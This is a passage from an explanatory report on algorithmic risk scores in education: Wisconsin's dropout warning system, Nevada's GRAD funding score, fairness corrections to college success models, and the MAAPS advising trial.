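Both estimates are positive but compatible with no effect. If the red label had no effect, chance would produce a gap of at least 4.8 points about one time in six. Results were similar for non-White pupils and for those who qualified for subsidised lunches. A separate test of whether the scores contained information about graduation beyond their inputs was also inconclusive.

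The Markup, which saw an early draft, reported in 2023 that the label may not have helped pupils at all, while the revised paper concludes that the system may have raised graduation rates by a few points. The estimate is consistent with both conclusions. A true effect of 4.8 points would be very large, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. That seems a lot to expect from changing a colour on a website that some counsellors check once a year. The researchers would have needed about four times as many pupils near the cut-off to detect an effect of that size reliably.

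The study also leaves out the pupils with the lowest scores, who were far from any cut-off. It compares pupils labelled red with pupils labelled yellow, so it could miss a benefit if schools helped yellow pupils too. Randomised trials of simpler early warning systems in other states have not produced clear gains either. In the largest trial, which covered 73 schools, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low marks did not change.

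### Whether a school needs a score for each pupil

In the second half of the study, Perdomo and colleagues examined whether Wisconsin needed individual scores. They trained two new models on about 160,000 past pupils and tested them on about 40,000 others. One model used all the inputs, while the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and local incomes, so it gave all pupils in the same school and year much the same score. They then compared the 11 percent of pupils each model rated most at risk, the same share as had received red labels.

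| The 11 percent most at risk | Model with all the data | Model with school and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Precision | 39% | 32% |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |
| Attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores, in standard deviations below the state average | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The simpler model did about as well as the red label, and just under 70 percent of pupils given that label graduated. The simpler model works because Wisconsin's schools are heavily segregated by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10 percent of its dropouts. More than two thirds of the pupils in those five are Black or Hispanic, and over 90 percent qualify for subsidised lunches. Within a school, race, gender and test scores are only weakly related to graduation.

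Perdomo and colleagues argue from this that individual prediction adds little. Suppose some form of help raises the chance of graduating by 5 points for any pupil whose chance is well below 95 percent, which includes nearly everyone on either list. Helping a group that graduates at 61 percent would then produce as many extra graduates as helping one that graduates at 68 percent. The school-based list needs no personal data and is easier to explain. It also allows remedies that can't be aimed at individual pupils, such as smaller classes and better buildings.

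The argument depends on help raising the graduation rate by the same 5 percentage points whatever the pupils' risk. Each list contains about 4,400 pupils in the test group, so either would produce 220 extra graduates. Suppose instead that help enables one in eight of the pupils who would not otherwise graduate to do so. The individual list contains about 1,720 such pupils and the school-based list about 1,410, so the first would produce about 215 extra graduates and the second about 176. Help could also work better for pupils on the school-based list, because they attend more often and have better test scores. The only effect measured in Wisconsin is for pupils near a cut-off, and it is too uncertain to show which of these is right.

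Segregation also explains less than the five schools suggest, because 90 percent of dropouts attended other schools. Ten percent of the test pupils were not on the school-based list even though the fuller model gave them less than a 90 percent chance of graduating, and they number nearly as many as the pupils on the list. Perdomo and colleagues accept that their method neglects struggling pupils in successful districts, but reply that schools there have fewer of them and more staff time for each. They expect similar results in Minnesota or Illinois but warn against assuming the same of places like New York City.

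Their conclusion on policy is easier to accept than the strict claim that the two lists are equal. Wisconsin already had several ways to find the pupils most at risk, but it lacked help known to change their outcomes. The research on jobseekers described earlier, which Perdomo also worked on, likewise found that an agency often gains more from helping more people than from improving its predictions.

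### Wisconsin takes the scores offline

On 12 October 2023, less than six months after The Markup's investigation, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction removed the data from its dashboards. It also withdrew a companion system that predicted readiness for college and work. In its notice, the department gave no reason beyond an evaluation of the systems' future, and told districts to keep using local data to prevent dropouts. The notice was still in place in August 2024. The Perdomo study appeared at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness in computing, in 2025.

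The withdrawal of the state's score did not end the practice of singling out pupils. Districts that follow the department's advice choose their own warning signs, and unless each one checks its errors by race, nobody will know whether those errors are spread more evenly than the state's were.

### Nevada puts money on a score

Nevada's new school funding formula pays a base amount for every pupil and adds a percentage for pupils with particular needs. The state once counted children as "at risk" if their family income qualified them for free or reduced-price school meals. That measure no longer separated pupils very well, since 82 percent now qualify. Most other states still define the category mainly by family poverty, according to the Commission on School Funding (2025), which reviews Nevada's formula.

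The replacement is the GRAD score, short for Graduation Related Analytic Data. Infinite Campus, a Minnesota company whose software holds the state's pupil records, uses machine learning to calculate it from roughly 70 facts about each child. Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm* reported that these include grades, lateness, absences, changes of address and immigrant status. Scores run from 50 to 150, according to The Nevada Independent, and a lower score means a lower chance of graduating. *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, by Educate Nevada Now, a group that campaigns for school funding, reports that state bodies applauded the project in 2020, before anyone had worked out how many children would qualify.

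A 2023 Nevada law defines at-risk pupils as the 20% who most need help to graduate, and each October the state selects the 20% with the lowest GRAD scores. The cut-off was a score of 72 at the time of The Nevada Independent's report. Figures from the Nevada Department of Education show how the number of at-risk pupils and the funding for them changed.

| | Under the school-meals measure | 2023–24, GRAD score | 2024–25, GRAD score |
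|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk pupils who bring in money | 271,618 | 63,049 | 60,727 |
| At-risk funding | $66.9 million | $197.8 million | $200.1 million |
| Funding per at-risk pupil | $246 | $3,138 | $3,294 |
| Washoe County's share | $4.3 million | $15.4 million | $10.4 million |

The number of children counted as at-risk fell by more than three quarters while funding tripled. Much of the anger over the new score was about the smaller count, and families whose children dropped out of the category had reason to be angry. But schools had been getting about $250 for each at-risk child, which buys very little, and the new amount can pay for real help for far fewer children. A state could concentrate its funding this way using any measure that picks out a small group.

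The score flagged 97,395 pupils for 2023–24, but Nevada provided no at-risk money for about a third of them. The state pays for only one category of need per child, and these pupils already counted as English learners or as having special educational needs.

### Unstable budgets

In October 2025 the state published *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research organisation WestEd and a consulting firm. It followed the 63,047 pupils who qualified in 2022–23 into the next year, when 29,408 of them (47 percent) no longer qualified. More than half of these, 16,984 pupils, no longer qualified because their scores had risen above the cutoff. Most of the rest had left Nevada's public schools, some by graduating. Almost as many pupils newly qualified, so the state total fell by only 3.6 percent.

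The changes did not cancel out as neatly at the district level. Tanner and colleagues compared the score with direct certification, which counts children whose families already receive public assistance such as food aid.

| District | At-risk pupils, 2022–23 | Change in a year under the GRAD score | Change in a year under direct certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark (Las Vegas) | 53,670 | 0% | −5% |
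| Washoe (Reno) | 5,057 | −36% | −7% |
| Lyon | 526 | −37% | −19% |
| Douglas | 171 | −43% | +1% |
| Lincoln | 43 | +63% | +4% |

Direct certification would have been steadier in eight of the eleven districts with figures. Clark, which has 85 percent of the state's at-risk pupils, is an exception, but its stability did not last. Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage*, published in May 2026, puts Clark's loss in the latest school year at $36 million.

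The group argues that the formula punishes success, because a pupil who improves with extra help loses the funding that paid for it. That may happen, but changes in scores are not evidence of it, because regression to the mean would lift many of the lowest scores anyway, as with the veterans on the suicide-risk list. The cutoff is also relative. A fifth of pupils fall below it every year by definition, so when one rises above it, another must drop below. The count would stay the same even if every pupil in Nevada improved equally, so it cannot show whether the money is working.

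Educate Nevada Now prefers direct certification, which it estimates would cover 90,000 to 100,000 children. At the present total, funding would be about $2,100 per child. The change would also leave out roughly a quarter of the pupils the score now flags, since only 74 percent of them are directly certified. In NSEA's *Public Comment* (2024), the state teachers' union, also concerned with poverty, asked officials to remember that the money originated in Victory Schools, a programme for schools in Nevada's lowest-income communities.

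### Whom the score flags, and whether it is right

According to Tanner and colleagues, the score flags 46 percent of Black pupils, 23 percent of Hispanic pupils, 9 percent of White pupils and 4 percent of Asian pupils. It flags 24 percent of boys and 17 percent of girls, and more than half of children in foster care. Flagged pupils also did worse in tests. In maths, 70 percent scored at the lowest of four levels, compared with 32 percent of other pupils.

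Tanner and colleagues take these overlaps as a sign that the algorithm finds pupils who need support. The overlaps are weak evidence of accuracy, because school marks are among the inputs, and a model that uses marks will flag pupils who do badly in tests. The researchers compare the score with broader measures on the assumption that the algorithm "accurately identifies a student's risk of not graduating". They do not report how many flagged pupils graduated, either statewide or for any group, so the study gives no precision, miss rates or false positive rates for Nevada. A flag rate of 46 percent for Black pupils could match, overstate or understate their real risk.

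Nevada could check how well the scores predicted graduation by comparing the scores of pupils who were in grade twelve in October 2022, when the state set its cutoff, with whether they graduated. This would need no new data. The same check won't be possible for the youngest children for years, because Infinite Campus scores pupils from kindergarten, and a five-year-old scored in 2022 would normally graduate in 2035.

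Accuracy means something different in Nevada because the money goes to schools, not to the pupils who attract it. In Wisconsin, a red label on the wrong child could waste a counsellor's time, while a missed child might get no help. In Nevada, if a score wrongly flags 20 pupils in a school and misses 20 others, the school still gets the right sum. But if the score underestimates the risk for 50 pupils at a school and puts them on the wrong side of the funding cutoff, the school loses about $165,000 a year. The most useful test for Nevada is therefore calibration by school and by group, which DEWS lacked.

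A Wisconsin counsellor who knew a child well could also ignore the label, but nobody can do that when a formula uses the score to set funding, as in Nevada. One Nevada principal told Educate Nevada Now about a homeless pupil who did not qualify for the extra funding after the school had worked hard to keep the pupil on track. Schools also record the marks and absences used to calculate the score, and they receive more money when scores are lower. Keeping the formula secret makes this harder to exploit, but it also prevents districts from checking surprising results or forecasting next year's budget.

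The Wisconsin argument for doing without individual scores fits Nevada's purpose better than Wisconsin's own. A state that funds schools needs to know how much need each school has, and facts about schools and districts change slowly enough to plan around. But the measure would need to be a good one. Nevada already rates schools from one to five stars, and 39 percent of at-risk pupils attend one-star schools, so funding only those schools would miss the other 61 percent.

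### Where Nevada's policy stands

The Nevada State Board of Education, which chose the score, set up a subcommittee to look for alternatives. The August minutes of the board's *"At-Risk" Subcommittee Meeting* (2025) record members' concerns about stability and transparency, and outside experts' warning against relying too much on opaque algorithms. The first alternatives combined direct certification with low test scores and identified about 10 to 20 percent of some 120,000 directly certified children, or 12,000 to 24,000 pupils, far fewer than the score does. In October the chair said she wanted a definition that covered about a fifth of all pupils, and the subcommittee asked for more modelling but made no decision.

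A 2025 law also required the Commission on School Funding to review the definition and how well it works. In April 2026 a working group was still waiting for data on what the at-risk money had achieved, according to the commission's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). WestEd's study had not covered that question. It found that the extra support for one-star schools raised test scores, especially in Clark County, but somewhat less for at-risk pupils than for their classmates.

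The score was still in use in May 2026. That month, the Commission on School Funding's *Bill Draft Request* (2026) listed the rule that a fixed fifth of pupils qualify as one of four possible subjects for the one bill the commission may propose at each regular legislative session. The commission had voted in March 2024 to remove this limit and let the State Board decide every two years how many pupils should qualify. The Nevada Department of Education's *Support Materials* page lists papers for the commission's meeting on 24 July 2026, including a second version of the bill and an analysis of how stable at-risk funding has been.

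Only the legislature, which next meets in regular session in 2027, can change the fixed fifth. The State Board could replace the score without a new law, because the existing law lets it choose the measures that define need. Any replacement would move part of the $200 million from some districts to others.

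## Predicting who finishes college, and attempts to even out the errors

Many colleges score their students much as Wisconsin scored its pupils, and use the scores to decide whom to offer tutoring or advice. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, cite a survey of nearly 1,000 American colleges and universities in which 89 percent reported some investment in predictive analytics. Advisers can see only some of the students who need them, so a model's errors affect which students get help.

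Three studies measured those errors for each group and then tried to even them out. They used records from Virginia's community colleges, a national survey and a public college in Ontario. All three were tests on past records, so no adviser saw the scores and no student gained or lost help because of them.

### Two models of Virginia's community college students

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built two models from the records of Virginia's 23 public community colleges. One predicts whether a student will earn a C or better in a particular course, and the other whether a student will earn a degree or certificate from the system within six years. Both are logistic regressions with nearly 300 inputs, such as earlier marks, credits earned and the average grade in the course. Neither uses race as an input. The figures below come from this working paper,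 but the journal version (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2025) revised some of them.

The researchers tested each model on later cohorts of students than those in its training data. They flagged every student whose score was below the average success rate in that data. The false positive rates in the table are derived from the other figures using Chouldechova's equation.

| | Course model: White / Black | Degree model: White / Black |
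|---|---|---|
| Did not succeed | 20% / 31% | 61% / 78% |
| AUC | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.89 / 0.88 |
| False positive rate | 14% / 21% | 20% / 36% |
| Miss rate | 48% / 40% | 16% / 9% |
| Precision | 49% / 56% | 87% / 90% |

Both models look too harsh on Black students when judged by the false positive rate. The course model had flagged 21 percent of the Black students who went on to pass their course, compared with 14 percent of the White students who did. Several earlier studies of college models compared errors this way and concluded that models are too pessimistic about Black students. If flagged students receive tutoring, such pessimism would send Black students more help than their risk warrants.

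Bird and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by looking at calibration. Among students with about the same course score, White students passed more often than Black students at nearly every level, so the course model underestimated Black students' risk relative to White students'. A college that started with the lowest-scoring students would reach some White students before Black students who were more likely to fail. As in Wisconsin, both disparities can exist at once because success rates differ so much between the groups.

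### How many places would change hands

To measure the effect on a list of fixed length, the researchers used a procedure from Obermeyer's study of health costs. They first listed every student who scored below a cut-off. If the Black students on the list succeeded less often than the White students, the researchers removed the White student with the highest score and added the Black student with the lowest score among those left off. They repeated this until both groups on the list succeeded equally often.

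When the course model flagged the lowest tenth of scores, the adjusted list had 23.3 percent more Black students and 14 percent fewer White students than the model's own list. The model flagged 14.1 percent of all Black students, and the adjusted list included 17.3 percent. These figures imply that about 87 of every 1,000 places on the model's list went to White students but would have gone to Black students on the adjusted list. The increase in Black students was between 23 and 25 percent at every cut-off up to the lowest 70 percent of scores.

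The degree model was less consistent. The adjusted list had over 20 percent more Black students when the college flagged the lowest fifth of scores, but only 4.4 percent more when it flagged the lowest half. The degree model's bias in the lowest tenth was nearly four times that in the lowest half in the working paper, and more than five times in the journal version. In the journal version, the course model's bias was larger in the lowest half than in the lowest tenth.

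These counts are probably too high, because the procedure compares the average success of all flagged students, not just those near the cut-off. Suppose every score is correct and a college flags every student whose chance of passing is 40 percent or less. If all the flagged White students have a 40 percent chance, while half of the flagged Black students have a 40 percent chance and half have a 20 percent chance, the average is 40 percent for White students and 30 percent for Black students. The procedure would start swapping students even though the model had made no mistake.

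This matters most for the degree model, whose scores in the lower half looked about equally well calibrated for Black and White students. When it flagged the lowest 30 percent, 4.1 percent of the flagged White students and 3.4 percent of the flagged Black students finished. Nearly all the flagged students left without a degree, so swapping one student for another would have made little difference to how much need the college reached. The course model's bias is better established, because it also appears among students with equal scores.

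A college cannot use the procedure as a correction because it requires the outcomes the college is trying to predict. Bird and colleagues therefore tested several changes to the models.

Adding race as an input and training separate models for Black and White students each reduced the course model's bias, especially among the lowest scores, without changing its AUC. Both changes made the degree model worse, slightly with the added input and markedly with separate models. Race had a substantial weight in the course model (−0.3) but almost none in the degree model (−0.03), which suggests that the degree model's other inputs already contained the information that race could add. The separate models also ranked each group on its own, so exactly a tenth of Black students were in the lowest tenth of their ranking, although far more than a tenth were in the lowest tenth overall.

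The bias remained when the researchers cut the number of other students in the training records to match the number of Black students, and when they separately gave Black students' records more weight. It also remained in models for a single popular course or degree programme, so it does not seem to come from Black and White students choosing different subjects.

The clearest clue to the source of the bias was how long students had been enrolled. The bias was more than twice as large for first-term students as for returning students, whose marks and credits the models could use. Black students were 17 to 25 percent more likely to have been enrolled for only one term. Bird and colleagues suggest adding school transcripts, intake surveys or activity on course websites, but did not test these.

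### Who the models expect to fail

Gándara and colleagues examined the same problem in four-year colleges. They used the Education Longitudinal Study of 2002, a US government survey that followed a national sample of tenth-graders. Their dataset has 15,244 students and 27 inputs, including family background, school grades and the type of school. The model predicts whether a student who attended a four-year college had a bachelor's degree eight years after the expected end of high school. No college uses this model, and the students finished high school around 2004, but the inputs resemble those colleges use.

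The researchers trained four kinds of model on 80 percent of the students and tested them on the rest, repeating the random split 30 times. All four predicted about 77 percent of outcomes correctly. This is a modest result, since predicting that every student would graduate would have been right for 72 percent of White students. The table gives the errors of one model, a random forest.

| | White | Asian | Black | Hispanic |
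|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not earn a degree | 28% | 27% | 44% | 37% |
| False positive rate (graduates the model expected to fail) | 12% | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| Miss rate (non-graduates the model expected to succeed) | 65% | 73% | 33% | 28% |

*Using AI to predict student success in higher education* (Gándara and Anahideh, 2025), a summary by two of the researchers, gives slightly different rates, including 20 percent for Black graduates and a miss rate of 61 percent for White students.

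In the table, the random forest was right for 73 to 76 percent of students in each of the four groups, although Gándara and colleagues describe the models as less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. The kind of mistake differed by group. The model more often wrongly predicted that Black and Hispanic graduates would not finish, and it far more often failed to identify White and Asian students who did not graduate.

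Which error matters more depends on how the score is used. If a college admitted students by such a score, it would turn away about one in five Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If it used the score to offer tutoring, it would overlook about two thirds of the White students and nearly three quarters of the Asian students who would leave without a degree. Gándara and colleagues note that false alarms could then direct more help to Black and Hispanic students, but warn that staff might come to see these students as likely to fail. They did not measure calibration, so their study cannot show whether, as in Virginia's course model, Black students were at greater risk than White students with the same score.

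### Correcting a model during training

The researchers tried four corrections on the random forest, two of which changed the data before training. One, reweighing, which IBM used on Medicaid records, barely changed the gaps. The other, the disparate impact remover, alters inputs other than race so that their distributions overlap between groups, which makes it harder for the model to infer a student's race from, for example, native language. It reduced the gaps for Black students in particular, but not for everyone.

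The other two corrections changed how the model was trained. The more effective one, exponentiated gradient reduction, uses equal treatment of groups as a constraint. The algorithm trains a model, measures how far its predictions break the constraint, gives more weight to the records that would reduce the gap, and trains again. After many rounds, it reaches a compromise between accuracy and the constraint. According to Gándara and Anahideh, correction during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates whom the model predicted would fail from 21 percent to about 2 percent.

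That apparent improvement can come simply from flagging fewer Hispanic students. The correction also narrowed the gap in miss rates. Hispanic students had the lowest miss rate, so the change probably left more Hispanic non-graduates unflagged. This trade-off would suit an admissions office but not a tutoring service.

The second training method, a meta-classifier, raised accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points. Constraints usually reduce accuracy, and the other corrections lowered it by a point or two, so a gain this large needs independent confirmation before a college relies on it. None of the four corrections eliminated the gaps.

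The corrections also required two groups of students, so the researchers put White and Asian students in one and everyone else in the other, which hid differences within each group. Results also varied much more from one random split of the data to the next for Black and Hispanic students than for White and Asian students.

### What a vendor contract leaves open

Gándara and colleagues did not test post-processing, which alters a model's predictions after training. They cite research in which it gave worse results, and they expect colleges to avoid it because it is controversial. Many colleges, however, have no other option because they buy either a finished product that delivers scores or an automated platform that selects and trains a model using the college's data.

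McConvey and colleagues studied what a mid-sized public college in Ontario could still do about fairness under such a contract. The college's data scientists could give the platform new data, but they could not adjust the model it chose and saw little of how it prepared the records. Under a typical contract, the vendor chooses the inputs, the definition of success and the training goal. The college keeps the scores and its own records of students' groups and outcomes, and it decides which scores lead to a flag.

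Colleges accept these terms partly because they cannot afford the staff to build models. The public share of Ontario colleges' funding fell from 54 to 32 percent over about a decade. Contracts can include a right to audit the model, but vendors often invoke trade secrecy, and few colleges have the expertise to carry out an audit.

McConvey and colleagues could not experiment on the college's live system, so they built a substitute of the same type, gradient-boosted trees, from the records of 168,550 first-semester students. The model scores students at enrolment, before they have any college marks, using 46 inputs that include age, gender and part of the postcode. Success means finishing the programme in the time allowed, so a student who transfers to another college counts as a failure. The model's AUC was 0.860, and the researchers then adjusted the scores to improve calibration.

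From that point the researchers treated the model as closed. They applied six corrections and measured the results on 42,138 students whose records they had not used for training. They chose these students at random rather than from later years, so the model may be less accurate for future students than it was in this test, particularly since Canada capped international student visas in 2024. They also cannot say how closely their model's predictions match those of the live system.

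The table shows how many of the 42,138 predictions each method changed when it tried to even out the results by age, gender or residency (domestic or international).

| Method | How it changes predictions | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Moves the one threshold that applies to everyone | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Adjusts the scores separately for each group | 23 | 0 | 0 |
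| Reject option | Relabels students near the threshold according to their group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Modification with bias scores | Reverses predictions that a formula links to group membership | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Replaces some predictions for the smallest group | 86 | 0 | 706 |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Gives each group its own threshold, aiming to flag half of it | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

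GetFair and the decoupled classifiers barely changed accuracy or the gaps between groups. The other four methods shifted errors in ways that a summary statistic can hide.

### Two corrections that favoured the wrong group

Before any correction, the model flagged 24 percent of domestic students and 8 percent of international students. The error rates imply that about 34 percent of domestic students and 16 percent of international students did not finish, and that about 80 percent of flags were correct in both groups. Because flags were equally reliable in both groups but the shares of students who did not finish differed, the groups' error rates had to differ too. The model missed 44 percent of the domestic students who did not finish and 56 percent of the international ones.

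The reject option method changes only the least certain predictions, those for students with an estimated chance of success between 40 and 60 percent. In that range, it predicts success for everyone in the disadvantaged group and failure for everyone else. Someone has to decide which group is disadvantaged, and in McConvey and colleagues' version it was the smallest. For residency, that was international students, whom the model already flagged much less often.

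Bias mitigation led to the same choice but took more steps. The original method uses the model's prediction for the same student in a different group. A college cannot get such predictions from a closed model, so the researchers trained a simple logistic regression on the college's own data as a substitute. They compared its predictions for each student and for an otherwise identical student from the other group. The researchers marked the fifth of students with the largest differences and trained another small model to recognise such cases. They then replaced the predictions for the students in the smallest group whom this model recognised.

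The table restates the results in the terms used here, where a flag means the model predicts that the student will not finish. Each cell gives the rate for domestic students, then for international students.

| | Flagged | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 24% / 8% | 8% / 2% | 44% / 56% |
| Reject option, favouring the smallest group | 29% / 8% | 12% / 2% | 38% / 58% |
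| Reject option, favouring the most-flagged group | 21% / 12% | 5% / 4% | 50% / 46% |
| Bias mitigation, favouring the smallest group | 24% / 4% | 8% / 1% | 44% / 77% |
| Group-balanced conformal prediction | 53% / 56% | 37% / 50% | 16% / 9% |

Bias mitigation removed the flags of 706 international students. The error rates imply that about four in five of them, some 570 students, did not finish. The method counted a prediction of success as a benefit, which it would be in admissions. But this system offers help to flagged students, so losing a flag meant dropping off the adviser's list. The correction therefore made struggling international students less likely to get help, even though the group was better off by the method's own measure.

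The reject option method worked much better when the researchers set it to favour the group with the most flags instead. The gap in flags narrowed from 16 points to under 9, and the error rates of the two groups became nearly equal. But while about 280 more international students who did not finish now had a flag, about 510 domestic students who did not finish lost theirs.

Bias mitigation changed nothing under the new rule because the researchers' version could act only on a minority. McConvey and colleagues acknowledge that these failures are partly due to their implementations. A careful college could choose which group the mitigation acts on, but neither a group's size nor its share of flags shows which students the college has served badly. A college that cannot inspect the software may not know that the software has chosen the group.

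### A gap that closed because the flags disappeared

Modification with bias scores produced the most misleading result. This method first uses a student's score alone to estimate how likely the student is to belong to each group. It then gives each prediction a bias score, which is high when the estimate strongly favors one group and the student's score is close to the threshold. Finally, it tries 100 cut-offs, reversing every prediction whose bias score exceeds the cut-off, and keeps the most accurate version in which the groups' error rates differ by no more than 5 points.

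The method met its target for gender. The false positive rate fell from 3.4 to 0.2 percent for women and from 6.9 to 0.5 percent for men, which nearly closed the gap. But the method did this by removing about two thirds of all flags, and the miss rate rose from 56 to 84 percent for women and from 41 to 73 percent for men. The error rates imply that about 3,400 students who did not finish were no longer flagged, along with about 1,450 who did finish.

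McConvey and colleagues call this pattern "fairness theatre", in which the numbers on the college's dashboard converge while the mistakes that affect students stay the same or get worse. They do not mean deliberate deception. A college under pressure to show equal results may have no other measure to look at.

A handful of errors in a very small group probably caused the method to reverse 4,842 predictions. The gap between women and men was already 3.5 points, within the 5-point limit. The gap that exceeded the limit was for students recorded as "unknown gender", a category that combines non-binary students, those who declined to answer and those with missing data. The test data contained 42 of these students, and the model had wrongly flagged six of the 18 who finished. The method set its cut-off on a separate part of the records, which would have contained about as few of them. It missed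 two thirds of the struggling students in this group as well.

### Why flagging half the students fails

Group-balanced conformal prediction sounds simpler. It sorts the students in each group by score and places the threshold in the middle, so the model flags about half of each group, whatever the group's base rate, and predicts success for the rest.

The method also reduced misses, from 44 to 16 percent among domestic students and from 56 to 9 percent among international students. But it flagged half of the international students who went on to finish, and only about a quarter of the flags in that group were right.

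The college's advisers could contact only 8 to 25 percent of students. McConvey and colleagues give the example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students. Flagging half would give each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term, compared with 16 to 50 at the usual rates. The advisers would have to choose among the flagged students, so the lower miss rate would not hold in practice. If they started with the lowest scores, they would return to something close to the original ranking, with its original gaps.

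The researchers chose the target of one half themselves. A target of 20 percent would have fitted the advisers' capacity and still given each group an equal share of flags, but it would have reached far fewer of the students who needed help. Their test does not show how even the errors would have been between groups at that target.

### When each remedy helps

Leaving race out of a model does not make its errors even. Virginia's course model had no race input and still underestimated Black students' risk. Adding race helped that model because it supplied information the other inputs lacked, but it did not help the degree model, which had little to gain. Yu and colleagues also found little change when they added race to the university model described earlier. A college can find out whether adding race would help by checking whether students from different groups with the same score succeed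 equally often. The Ontario study provides no evidence on this question because the college's data did not include race.

More data helps if it adds new information about each student. Giving more weight to some records did little to even out the errors in Virginia or in the national survey, but Virginia's models were much less biased for students who already had college marks. The Ontario model makes its predictions before students have any marks, which is the worst time by this standard. Waiting for the first results of the term would probably do more than correcting the scores, but colleges would reach students later. McConvey and colleagues note that a vendor may charge extra for updated scores.

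Changing thresholds changes which students the model misjudges, but it adds no new information about them. It can be worthwhile if the groups are large enough to measure, advisers still have time for everyone on the list, and the college has decided which error it most wants to reduce. The adjusted reject option met the first two conditions, but whether its result was better depends on which error the college most wants to reduce. None of the six methods handles two characteristics at once, so an older international student, for example, may gain from one correction and lose from another. Only a trial can show whether advisers' help improves anyone's chance of finishing.

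A college can still check a closed model for bias. Bird and colleagues note that most of their tests need only the scores and the students' eventual outcomes, so a college can ask its vendor for the raw scores and keep them. They also advise colleges to demand evidence of how the product performs at similar institutions. McConvey and colleagues would add contract terms that require regular audits and disclosure of the training data and the choice of inputs, provide remedies when gaps exceed an agreed limit, and allow retraining when the student body changes. They doubt that a single college has the bargaining power to get these terms.

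Bird and colleagues built their Virginia models with ordinary logistic regression and records the state system already held. A more complex random forest raised the AUC by only about 1 percent. A group of public colleges could plausibly build their own models this way and keep control of the inputs, the outcome and the training, which they would usually lose under a vendor contract.

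## Trials of advising guided by risk scores

To find out whether advising guided by risk scores helps students, researchers have to compare students who received it with similar students who did not. The most detailed such comparison, a trial at 11 American public universities, found no overall effect on graduation but a large gain at one campus.

### The MAAPS trial

Georgia State University led Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a randomised pilot, and the US Department of Education paid for most of it. The research organisation Ithaka S+R evaluated the pilot independently. Its report, *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, May 2023), gives the results after six years.

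In summer 2016 the universities identified 20,018 new students who qualified for Pell grants (federal aid for low-income students) or were in the first generation of their family to attend college. Ithaka S+R selected 10,946 of them at random and then, within each university, randomly assigned them to the new advising or the usual kind. After excluding students who were ineligible, opted out or died, it compared 4,945 students assigned to the new advising with 5,092 assigned to the usual kind.

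Each student in the first group had a dedicated adviser, and most of these advisers started with 150 students or fewer. The advisers were supposed to review degree plans regularly and watch for early alerts, which came partly from an analytics system. They were also supposed to contact students when a plan or an alert suggested trouble. Students in the comparison group typically had advisers with larger caseloads who made less effort to reach them.

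The universities chose students by income and family background, not by risk score, and used the alerts only afterwards. The trial tested extra advisers, degree planning and alerts together, so it cannot show how much the scores contributed.

After six years, 70 percent of each group had a bachelor's degree. In its four-year report, from June 2021, Ithaka S+R found that both groups had earned 109.5 credits on average. The margins of error are about two percentage points for the graduation rate and two credits for the average earned, so a large average effect is very unlikely.

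The table gives the graduation results by campus. Ithaka S+R refers to nine of the campuses by number instead of name, but their sample sizes show which campuses they are. The intervals are approximate because they are calculated from rounded standard errors.

| University | Comparison group graduating | Effect of the new advising (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia State | 61% | +7 | +1 to +13 |
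| Texas at Austin | 83% | +2 | −6 to +10 |
| Michigan State | 72% | +1 | −5 to +7 |
| Oregon State | 68% | 0 | −6 to +6 |
| Purdue | 82% | −1 | −5 to +3 |
| California, Riverside | 78% | −1 | −7 to +5 |
| Central Florida | 77% | −1 | −7 to +5 |
| Iowa State | 68% | −2 | −8 to +4 |
| Kansas | 62% | −2 | −8 to +4 |
| Ohio State | 59% | −2 | −8 to +4 |
| Arizona State | 69% | −4 | −10 to +2 |
| All 11 | 70% | 0 | −2 to +2 |

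At Riverside, the share of students who had graduated or were still enrolled was 5 percentage points lower in the advised group, with an interval from about −9 to 0. The difference reflects a small number of students, as 20 advised students were still enrolled without a degree, compared with 38 in the comparison group.

The trial's early results had looked better. *Proactive Advising*, a page by the University Innovation Alliance, the network of universities behind the trial, reported positive results at five campuses as of autumn 2019, with statistically significant results at three. Ithaka S+R's early analysis found significant or nearly significant gains at Georgia State, Oregon State and Purdue. By the end of the fourth year, the gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded.

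### Why Georgia State's result may not carry over

Part of Georgia State's gain could be luck. If the advising had no effect anywhere, there would still be a nearly one-in-five chance of at least one of the 11 campuses showing a result this unlikely. But Georgia State's advised students were also ahead after four years, by 5.6 credits (interval roughly +1 to +11) and 0.16 grade points, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

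Black students account for almost all of the gain. Among them, 70 percent of the advised group graduated, compared with 55 percent of the comparison group, while the difference among other students was one point. Ithaka S+R suggests that Black students gained more because they received more advising, although Georgia State's alerts do not use race. Over four years, advisers logged an average of 23.3 interactions with each Black student and 21.2 with each of the others. Two extra interactions seem too few to explain the difference in graduation rates. Ithaka S+R added the comparison by race partway through the study, after a request, so it needs confirming in a new trial.

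Georgia State was unusual in already having a central advising office, so the MAAPS adviser could become a student's only adviser. Eight other universities left students with their departmental adviser and added the MAAPS adviser as a second. Departmental advisers questioned what the MAAPS advisers were for, and students often preferred the adviser they knew. At four universities, between a third and half of the students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person by the end of the second year. Six universities lost advisers or other staff in that time, which pushed caseloads well above 150. A few had no working alert system for the first half of the programme.

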